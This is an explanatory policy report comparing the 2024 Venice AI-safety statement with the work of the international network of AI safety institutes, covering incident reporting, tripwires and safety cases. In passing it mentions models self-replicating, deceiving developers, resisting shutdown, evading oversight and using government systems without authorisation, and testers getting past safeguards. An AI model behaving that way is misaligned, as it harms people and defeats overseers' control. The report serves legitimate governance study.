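# The Venice proposals for AI emergency preparedness and the network of national AI safety institutes

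## The Venice statement and the network of AI safety institutes

In September 2024 a group of scientists from China, Singapore and the West met in Venice and asked governments to prepare together for emergencies that advanced AI systems, meaning those at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build, might cause. Ten weeks later, in San Francisco, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the public bodies where government scientists test such systems. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Both groups wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but the scientists wanted states to make commitments to one another under an international body, while the governments set up a forum for technical experts.

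### The dialogues and the Venice meeting

The Venice meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings Chinese and Western researchers together to discuss the most serious risks from AI. Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, ran that first dialogue with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, as FAR.AI's staff reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

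At the next dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A red line is a limit on behaviour or capability that no AI system should be allowed to cross. The Beijing list covers systems that copy or improve themselves without human direction, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice the participants turned to how to keep developers from crossing these lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). A fourth dialogue followed in Shanghai in July 2025.

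Participants come as experts and do not negotiate for their governments. Diplomats call such unofficial talks "track II". *International AI Safety Dialogues*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on the literature about these talks to advise organisers. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared the series with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began to discuss nuclear weapons in 1957. He credits those conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is generous for a series less than a year old, and Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, one of the two hosts in Venice. It does convey the organisers' hope of slowly influencing the people who sign treaties.

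The other host was the Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI and now, as it states in *Our mission*, an independent non-profit. The meeting lasted three days, which FAR.AI gives as 6–8 September, though the series' own page gives 5–8 September. The participants dated their statement 8 September and published it on 16 September.

IDAIS's page for the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists thirty-three signatories. About a third work at Chinese institutions. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part remotely and signed. Two signatories worked at companies that build advanced models: Tang Jie, chief scientist of China's Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Six worked for the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute, leaving about twenty-seven outside signatories. Two came from bodies close to the future network: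 Kwok-Yan Lam, executive director of Singapore's AI safety institute, and Ong Chen Hui of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore regulator.

On the first day the participants discussed topics including AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and they based the statement on those discussions. On the second day a group of policymakers joined them, along with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and other experts. The scientists presented the statement to the policymakers, and everyone then discussed how the international community might carry it out. The organisers' press release, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), gives this account but names no serving minister. A New York Times report, which the website Portside reprinted in *Sunday Science*, mentions only former government officials, namely Robinson and Fu Ying, who was once a diplomat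 in China's foreign ministry. It is therefore unclear how many of the policymakers could act on the proposals.

### Three proposals, and a demand to go further

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University and a signatory, described the gap to the Times reporter. Suppose that six months from now someone detects models that are starting to improve themselves: "who are you going to call?" She and the other signatories answered with three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice statement:

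1. Under emergency preparedness agreements, national AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and commit to model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans.
2. Under a safety assurance framework, developers would have to make a safety case before deploying any model whose capabilities exceed set thresholds, with independent audits and with monitoring after release.
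3. Independent research, with money from many governments and philanthropists, would produce verification methods by which states could check the safety claims of developers and perhaps of one another.

A tripwire is an observable condition that the parties agree in advance will trigger a set response. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The thresholds in the second proposal are early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability that indicate a model may be close to a red line.

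Three further terms describe ways of checking, and people often confuse them. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In an audit, an independent party with access to a developer's staff, systems and records checks the developer's claims. Verification is any method of confirming another party's safety claim without relying on that party's word. For example, someone who asks a chatbot dangerous questions to see how it responds is running an evaluation. To audit the company that developed it, the same person would have to interview engineers and read internal files. To verify the audit's result, a rival government would need a reason to believe it other than the auditor's reputation.

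The signatories called the summits and the new institutes "laudable" and insisted that states "must sufficiently resource AI Safety Institutes", but they also wrote that "states must go further than they do today." They proposed that each state first develop authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders, and that these authorities together write a global contingency plan. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

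The Venice signatories wrote that states should develop "authorities", which suggests they did not think the existing institutes were enough. An authority needs legal power over companies to register models and reject inadequate safety cases, and most of the institutes had no such power.

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some governments built new organisations and others gave the job to existing ones, as the think tank CFG noted in *The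 global AI safety institute network, explained*.

In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides the institutes' work into research, testing and guidance. Araujo, Fort and Guest, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), divide it into research, standards and international cooperation, and treat testing as part of research.

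In a typical example of their work, the American and British institutes published preliminary findings in November 2024 on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and whether its safeguards held. TIME reported that testers could "routinely" get round the safeguards. The institutes had pre-release access, which means a developer lets outside testers use a model before it is public. In the United States, that access rested on companies' voluntary commitments to cooperate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the San Francisco meeting that same week that he favoured making the testing of advanced systems mandatory.

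CSIS identified nine functions in the public statements of the network's members and their officials. Most members concentrated on seven of them, including research, testing, publishing guidelines and bringing experts together. Only the European Union's AI Office also investigated breaches of regulations. The other members respond to a worrying test result by talking to the developer or publishing a report, and their ordinary remit does not let them hold back a release.

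The institutes were also small. CSIS found that annual budgets were around $10 million in the autumn of 2024 and that the more established institutes employed some 20 to 30 people. The European unit expected to have about 50. Britain was the exception at roughly £50 million a year, though that figure is hard to reconcile with CFG's figure of £100 million secured until 2030. Kenya and Australia had not yet made clear whether they would set up an institute. Given these limits, the call in Venice for sufficient resources seems practical.

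### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network has two founding texts. At the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the Bletchley summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Six months later, the members adopted a mission statement as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

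| | Seoul Statement of Intent | Mission statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | 21 November 2024 |
| Authors | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Institutes and offices of nine countries and the European Commission |
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety; "shared ambition" to develop a network | A forum for technical experts; a common understanding of risks and remedies |
| Areas of work | Research, testing and guidance, with a list of possible joint steps | Research, testing, guidance, inclusion of other countries |
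| AI incidents | Monitoring, as a possible step | No mention |
| Legal force | Statement of intent, no obligations | Statement of intent, no obligations |
| Secretariat | None | None |
| Budget | None | None |

One paragraph of the Seoul text comes closest to what the scientists later wanted. It says that steps towards a common scientific understanding "may include" "the sharing of information about models, including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate" and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". The leaders wrote nothing else on either subject, and did not settle who shares what with whom, or how soon. Monitoring is also weaker than reporting, since a government can monitor incidents by following the news, while a reporting system needs someone who is required to send reports and someone who receives them.

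In the mission statement, the members did not repeat the Seoul text's language on incidents or include incident monitoring among their priorities. They did affirm the Seoul text and say that they were building on it, so incident monitoring arguably stayed within the network's scope. They also hedged the work they did choose. They "intend" and "plan" to act in line with their existing mandates, and the description of each of the four areas contains either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Some of that caution may have had a legal cause, since CSIS had warned before the launch that the institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

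Neither text contains a deadline, a ratification clause or a penalty. The mission statement was also written by the heads of technical institutes, most of which are inside standards agencies, ministries or research organisations. The heads could promise little beyond their own staff's time, whereas the national leaders in Seoul could at least in principle have promised something on behalf of their states.

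The network started without a secretariat, although IAPS had recommended one with some permanent staff, along with three tiers of membership, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. *Safer together*, by The Future Society, another think tank, laid out three options: a secretariat that rotates among members, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. It also suggested that the network could respond quickly to AI failures across borders if it had agreed procedures for sharing data and for emergency communication. The members started with the United States as chair and left governance, structure and the frequency of meetings for discussion in San Francisco, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), a fact sheet by NIST, the US standards agency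 that housed the American institute.

The "more than $11 million" in the same fact sheet is money that government agencies and private funders, including South Korea, Australia and the Knight Foundation, had pledged for research on the risks of synthetic content such as fraudulent images and voices. Each funder kept control of its own share and there was no common fund, so the figure is not a network budget.

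#### Who belongs

Nine of the eleven Seoul signatories became founding members of the network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, was the tenth. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, are not among the founders. CSIS had counted them as potential members until the American government announced the final list in September 2024, and it gave no reason for the change. The European Commission's seat does not fully explain their absence, because France has its own seat.

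China is on neither list, although it had attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK pointed out in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. In this the network differs from the Venice meeting, which included Chinese scientists. The scientists in Venice had asked states to treat AI safety as "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from the wider rivalry over AI. In San Francisco, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, told the participants in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary who had announced the network in Seoul, spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". An emergency plan among the network's ten members could be useful, but it would leave out China, the home country of about a third of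 the people who had asked for such a plan.

#### Which came first

Raimondo announced the network in May 2024, before the scientists published the Venice statement, as NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce...* (2024) shows. The American government's announcement of the San Francisco meeting on 18 September, two days after the statement, was therefore not a reply to it. The leaders in Seoul wrote their text almost four months before the Venice meeting, so they cannot have drawn on its statement. Only the network's mission statement and its members' later actions could show any influence from Venice.

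The scientists knew about the institutes, approved of them and wanted more money for them, but regarded them as a first step and asked for further ones. The Venice proposals and the network were therefore never rival designs, and it would be unfair to fault the network for not doing things its members never said they would do. The fair question is whether governments took the further steps, through the network or otherwise.

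### What would count as uptake

"The network took up a Venice proposal" can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

It can mean that a term or recommendation from the Venice statement also appears in a text by the network. Anyone can check this by comparing the documents. Similar wording proves little by itself, because people in this field share a vocabulary and go to the same conferences. "Testing", "thresholds" and "incidents" were in general use well before September 2024.

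It can also mean that the network performs the same function, whatever its members call it. The evidence then has to come from practice, such as a report that one national authority sent to another under an agreed incident-reporting procedure, or an audit in which an independent party saw a developer's records. A joint test of a public model is useful, but having civil servants run it doesn't make it an audit. For every arrangement, it helps to ask who must act, who receives the result, and what happens if nobody acts.

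The claim that the Venice statement caused the network to act is the hardest to support. It requires evidence such as minutes, testimony from an official who was present, or a network document that cites the statement. A change in a draft would also be good evidence if it came after the scientists presented their text and had no earlier source. Timing alone is not enough, as the announcement of 18 September shows.

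There is some evidence that the Venice proposals reached the network, but it is thin. The most obvious route would be through the Singaporean signatories, Lam and Ong, because Singapore's institute was a founding member and helped to lead the network's first joint test. However, their signatures are not evidence that either of them raised the proposals with other members. Around the time of the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, said in a remark published by FAR.AI that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when writing their policies. He was speaking about the whole series and named no particular policy. China, the only country he named, is outside the network.

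The three tests can give different results, as incident reporting shows. The Seoul leaders listed incident monitoring as a possible step, and the Venice signatories called for incident reporting. The wording is similar, but the Seoul text is older. Neither founding text assigns anyone to receive reports, so there was no shared function in November 2024. If the members had built a reporting system later, they could have been following their own leaders in Seoul just as easily as the scientists in Venice, and we could only tell which from documents or witnesses.

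## Emergency preparedness: registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans

Hadfield asked whom to call when a model starts to improve itself. Under the first Venice proposal, every state would have an authority to receive such reports, and each authority would belong to an international body through which it could warn the others. The signatories described this arrangement in a few paragraphs and left much unspecified.

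### How the arrangement would work

The scientists wanted states to start with their own domestic authorities. An authority needs information from developers to detect an incident. It also needs the power to make them respond, for example by disconnecting a model or stopping its training. The text that IDAIS published does not list these powers.

An international body would bring the authorities together to develop and audit safety regulations. Auditing here means checking each state's rules, not a company's records. The version Gardels printed has "eventual auditing", but IDAIS's text does not include "eventual", so there auditing is part of the body's work from the start. The body would also ensure that each state adopts a minimum set of safety measures. That is a much bigger job than hosting meetings, because someone would have to assess what a government had done and tell it if that was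 not enough.

Before anything has gone wrong, a developer registers its model with its national authority and discloses some facts about it. The signatories did not say which facts, though the obvious ones are the model's test results and the name of an emergency contact who can be reached at any hour. When the authority learns of a flaw in one model, it can use the register to find out who runs that model and who runs similar ones.

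When an incident occurs, the developer reports it to the authority, which investigates and warns its counterparts in other countries if the same thing could happen there. In their second proposal, the signatories also suggested central databases of incidents, which would let analysts notice patterns across reports.

A tripwire is an event for which the parties have agreed on a response in advance. The signatories gave no example, but governments could agree, for example, that if a model under test copies itself to an outside server without being instructed to, its developer must suspend all use of it and the national authority must inform every other authority within a day. Agreeing in advance avoids a debate about whether the event is serious at a time when the developer may have commercial reasons to wait and its government may have diplomatic ones.

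A contingency plan covers cases where the suspension comes too late. The signatories did not specify its contents either, but any plan has to settle who leads, who must be told, and what each government does in the first hours. For instance, if a model had spread to data centres in four countries, officials would need to know who asks which company to switch off which machines.

The statement is slightly inconsistent about which of these measures are compulsory. In the summary, the authorities commit to all of them. In the longer passage, the minimum set that the body would ensure includes registration, disclosure and tripwires, while "experts and safety authorities" should establish incident reporting and contingency plans. This may be loose drafting, but on a literal reading, a state could meet the minimum without ever reporting an incident to another state.

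Enforcement would come later, once methods existed for verifying compliance. Members could then use incentives and penalties, and the statement's example is making access to markets depend on compliance with global standards. Under such a rule, if a country ignored the agreed tripwires, its developers could not sell their models in the other members' markets. The threat would work only if those markets were large and their governments were prepared to do without the products. It could also work on a country that never joined, as long as its companies wanted foreign customers.

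At the time, the technology news site Futurism pointed out that the signatories had not said whether the body would be part of the United Nations, and that they were vague about the exact risks. Both complaints are fair. The choice of host would decide, among other things, whether China had a seat.

### The network's texts, clause by clause

The comparison below covers the two founding texts, the network's statement on risk assessment from the day before its launch, and its members' published accounts of their work up to July 2026. "Partly present" means the members wrote about something related that lacks an essential part of the Venice measure.

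| Venice element | Seoul statement, May 2024 | Network texts, November 2024 | Later output, to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities that detect and respond | Partly present: institutes for research, testing and guidance | Partly present: institutes that test and advise | Partly present: no new powers |
| International body | Partly present: ambition to form a network | Partly present: forum for technical experts | Partly present: same forum, Britain as coordinator |
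| Model registration | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Disclosure about models | Partly present: sharing information "as appropriate" | Partly present: sharing test results "as appropriate" | Partly present: advice on what evaluators should publish |
| Incident reporting | Partly present: monitoring, as a possible step | Partly present: monitoring of harms after release | Absent |
| Tripwires | Absent | Partly present: risk tolerance that members "can" define in advance | Absent |
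| Global contingency plan | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Penalties, such as loss of market access | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans are not fully present in any period. The members came closest to tripwires in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) says that an institute can define its risk tolerance in advance, so that a given level of risk leads to a particular set of countermeasures, as a tripwire would. However, it specifies no risk levels or countermeasures, and it lets members adapt any assessment to their own frameworks. If one member's institute found that a model exceeded the institute's risk tolerance, it would not have to tell the other members, and they would not have to act.

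The risk statement appeared ten weeks after the Venice statement, which could therefore have influenced it. However, the risk statement does not list the Venice statement among the work it builds on, which includes the Bletchley and Seoul texts, work at the OECD and in the G7, and the safety commitments that companies had made earlier in 2024. It also states that institutes should monitor harms after a model's release. This is the only passage in the network's launch texts that touches on incidents, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) does not mention them.

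After that the members moved further away from emergencies. When they renamed the network in December 2025, they committed themselves to the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* justifies this mainly by citing public trust and the economic benefits of adopting AI. In February 2026 the members published eight areas of consensus, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. All eight concern how to run or report a test. For example, the members agree that evaluations need clear objectives and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.

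In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote it for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, and limited it to tests that software can grade. The document does not cover propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or explain how to interpret results. Both would matter in an emergency. Several of the Beijing red lines, such as those on deception and seeking power, are partly about what a model tends to do, so a test of ability alone would not show whether a model was about to cross them. Interpretation matters because a tripwire is an agreement that a certain result requires action.

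The members said they may cover such areas in future documents, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as the members' next priority. It also summarises the French institute's advice that evaluators with few resources should first work out which results would change somebody's next step. The institute wrote this advice to help evaluators save time and money, but it is a sensible rule for tripwires as well.

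Officials at the institutes may well phone one another when something worrying happens, though published documents could not show this. An informal call might be quicker than a formal procedure, but nobody outside the institutes can rely on these calls, and they may stop when the officials involved change jobs.

### Reporting duties in national and regional law

Governments put duties to report AI incidents into domestic and European law and, in the American case, into a White House statement.

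| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Duty to inform governments elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None beyond the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | None beyond the EU |
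| California | Developers of frontier models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | None |
| US task force, October 2026 | All AI companies | Federal government | Immediately | None announced |

#### The European Union

The European Union has the most detailed system. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before the Venice meeting, so the Venice proposals cannot have inspired its reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of "general-purpose models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general models, to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

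Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to require a report, and that the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of it.

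The first report can therefore contain little detail, but the developer has to keep adding to it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the developer files an initial report within 2 to 15 days, an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. It must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. The code provides the details of incident reporting, which the Venice signatories had asked for without elaborating.

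Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups that drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Bengio was also a convener of the Venice dialogue. The European Commission appointed the chairs about nine months before they finished, according to their statement on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, so Bengio took up the work within weeks of signing the Venice statement. This personal link between the proposal and a working procedure is closer than any the network offers. It is still weak evidence of influence, since lawmakers had already decided that developers must report incidents, and Bengio's role as a chair does not show who suggested the deadlines.

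Developers may fear that reporting an incident will count against them. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal notes that the Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The firm also explains why to require records before an incident happens. The relevant information is often scattered, and it may have been overwritten by the time the provider notices the incident.

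Article 73 is a separate rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone may have died, or two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a provider may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later analysis without first informing the authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement matters less for the Venice proposal, which mainly concerns the general models that Article 55 covers.

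The European system also contains something like the registration that the scientists wanted. Before placing each such model on the European market, a developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a report describing the model and the risks the developer sees in it. But a developer can use a model inside its own company indefinitely without reporting it.

#### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles earthquakes and wildfires. Of the recipients in the table, it is the closest to an ordinary emergency authority. The Act defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, so a model that breaks into a computer system and hurts nobody may not qualify,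 unless it also deceived its developer in a way that points to a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

The US had no general federal duty to report AI incidents until October 2026, and it is debatable whether it has one now. On 4 October President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation, the task force told all AI companies that they had to report such incidents and repair the damage. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called this a national security obligation and specified no penalty. A report by the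 Polish broadcaster RMF24, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, adds that companies must report immediately and that the task force will not tolerate delays.

Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the developers. Turkey's state broadcaster went further in TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, which treats the statement as the end of voluntary disclosure. That seems premature, because on 17 October, eight days after the task force called reporting obligatory, Clayton said its members were still developing the reporting process. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as something they were considering. At their first meeting, the members planned procedures for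 developers to warn the government of hacks and other problems but did not discuss new laws or regulations, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. A company that did not report an incident would certainly anger the White House, but it is much less clear which law it would break.

The details were still missing a month later. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 November the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for reporting. The members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange threat information, was due to expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will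 have less legal protection for sharing this information just when the White House wants them to share more.

A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in June 2026 is more precise. The Department of Commerce would designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, reportable events would include a model resisting shutdown or trying to evade human oversight, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones. These are close to the Beijing red lines. For the gravest cases, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. The bill thus answers Hadfield's question by having the developer call the Secretary of Commerce,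 who would call Congress. It is not law, and it would not require anyone to notify the British or Chinese governments.

### The OECD format and the problem of borders

An incident report can reach another country if the developer sends it to a regulator there, or if the authority that first receives it passes it on.

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, so an American company has to report serious incidents to the European AI Office as well as to California. This duplicates work for the companies. It also means the AI Office could learn about an American incident directly from the developer, while the British and Japanese institutes learn about it from the press. The AI Office is itself a member of the network, and in July 2025 it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part of a joint test of AI agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes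 to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). But no published network text sets out a procedure for telling the other nine members about the incident reports it receives.

European law would not necessarily stop the Commission from sharing confidential information abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act allows it to exchange such information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have agreed on how to protect it. The network's members could have negotiated such an agreement without creating a new organisation, and it would have given them a modest version of what the scientists wanted.

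Reports are also easier to share if they have the same form. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. It has also written a Common Reporting Framework that sets out what an incident report should contain. The European Commission (2025) named both in its draft guidance on Article 73 and wrote that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible".

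It is uncertain how far this alignment extends. The draft guidance covers high-risk systems but not the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The most capable models, which worried the scientists most, therefore come under the template with the weaker declared link to the OECD.

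Even a perfect common format would only let an analyst compare a Japanese report with a French one if the analyst had both. It would not oblige Japan to send anything to France. The format also leaves out China, as the network does, because China is not a member of the OECD. Governments did not announce arrangements for warning each other until the autumn of 2026. These were an incident channel between the United States and China and an alert system in a declaration that states signed in Paris. That October, about 400 scientists were still asking for an international registry of significant security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

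### Agreeing on tripwires before anyone can measure the risk

A serious objection to the whole proposal is that the dangers may not yet be understood well enough to measure or plan for. A tripwire needs a condition that all parties can observe and that really indicates danger. If nobody can yet measure how close a model is to escaping human control, for example, any threshold that governments agree on would be arbitrary. If it were too low, they would suspend harmless models until everybody learned to ignore the alarm. They would feel safe when they were not if the threshold were too high or the test measured the wrong thing. Contingency plans have a similar weakness, because it is hard to rehearse for an event that nobody can describe.

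The network's work supports the objection. More than a year after the launch, its members and their industry guests still considered it an open question whether evaluations should use risk models at all. A risk model is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Without one, there is no good reason to set a tripwire at one score rather than another. The Venice signatories acknowledged this difficulty, writing that the field had to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model.

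They replied that states should agree on preparations for advanced systems "regardless of their development timescale". The organisers argue in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that such systems will probably arrive in the coming decades but could arrive very soon, so the risks may emerge at any time. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to begin, because governments need years to negotiate an agreement and may not get that much warning.

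That is a good answer to the objection that it is too early, but it does little to address the objection that it is too vague. A minister could accept that the danger might come next year and still not know which number to write into the treaty.

The proposal is stronger when its measures are judged separately, because some depend less on measurement than others. A register needs only a rule about which models belong in it, not a theory of risk. Incident reporting depends on events, which people can often recognise even when they could not have predicted them. For example, the European deadlines require a developer to report within two days once a power grid has failed, and the drafters could agree on this without measuring a model's ability to disrupt the grid. That rule is also a small tripwire, although the only response it triggers is a report.

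Governments could agree on stronger responses to other observable events. For example, an investigator can establish from server logs that a model entered a computer system without permission, and such intrusions occurred in 2026. Tripwires based on capability are harder because they are meant to go off before any harm occurs, so they depend on tests that predict it. The objection is strongest against these tripwires, but it also has some force against event-based rules when the event is badly defined. The American task force demanded reports of security incidents before it had finished working out how companies should report them.

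Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, proposes instead that diplomats draft crisis agreements now and leave disputes about enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until states decide whether to approve them. Existing organisations could also write procedures within their own mandates without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and a UN office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. However, such agreements tend to fail over enforcement and sovereignty, and an unapproved draft does not oblige anyone to act. Officials in a crisis would still be better off with a draft than without one.

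If governments wait for the science before they collect incident reports, researchers will also have less evidence to work with, because incidents are one of the main sources of the missing knowledge. After a closed-door discussion of AI incidents, The Future Society (2026) judged preparedness for severe risks inadequate and urged governments to strengthen existing institutions so they can detect, investigate and learn from incidents before they spread.

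Capabilities are hard to measure, which is a good reason to be careful with capability tripwires, especially if a state would lose market access for ignoring one. It doesn't justify having no register, no exchange of incident reports and no list of people to call. The EU and California wrote reporting rules with deadlines while the science of evaluation was still immature, so something else must explain why the network's members never agreed to send such reports to one another.

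## Safety cases and audits set against the network's shared testing

The Venice signatories intended their second proposal, the Safety Assurance Framework, to stop dangerous systems before they caused incidents that would need reporting. A developer would have to convince a national authority that its system will not cross a red line. The network's members tested models together and wrote advice on testing, but developers did not have to make such a case to them.

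### What a developer would have to prove

Under the framework, the amount of proof required depends on what a model can do. Scientists would first have to agree on the risks and the red lines, and states would then set early-warning thresholds below those lines. The signatories gave no worked example, but one red line might prohibit AI systems that carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. The early-warning threshold might then be the ability to break into a practice network with occasional hints from an expert. A model with that ability has not crossed the red line, but its successor might, or the testers might have underestimated it.

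Limited testing is enough below the thresholds, but above them the text that IDAIS published requires the developer to submit a "high-confidence safety case", by which the signatories meant a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case would also cover the company, including its incentives and lines of accountability. For example, a reader might want to know whether the managers who approve a release also earn a bonus for shipping on time.

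The signatories wanted states to require independent auditors to check developers' claims before deployment. They were more tentative about the strictest step, saying that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer deploys the model or trains it further. Including training makes sense because a company can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it. The passage ties only the expert approval to the thresholds, so it is unclear whether a model below them would need an audit.

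After release, the developer would automatically monitor the model's behaviour, and someone would report where critical systems had come to depend on AI. Automatic checks would also cover the assumptions in the model's safety case. For instance, if the case assumes that the model has no internet connection, a check would shut the model down safely when it gains one.

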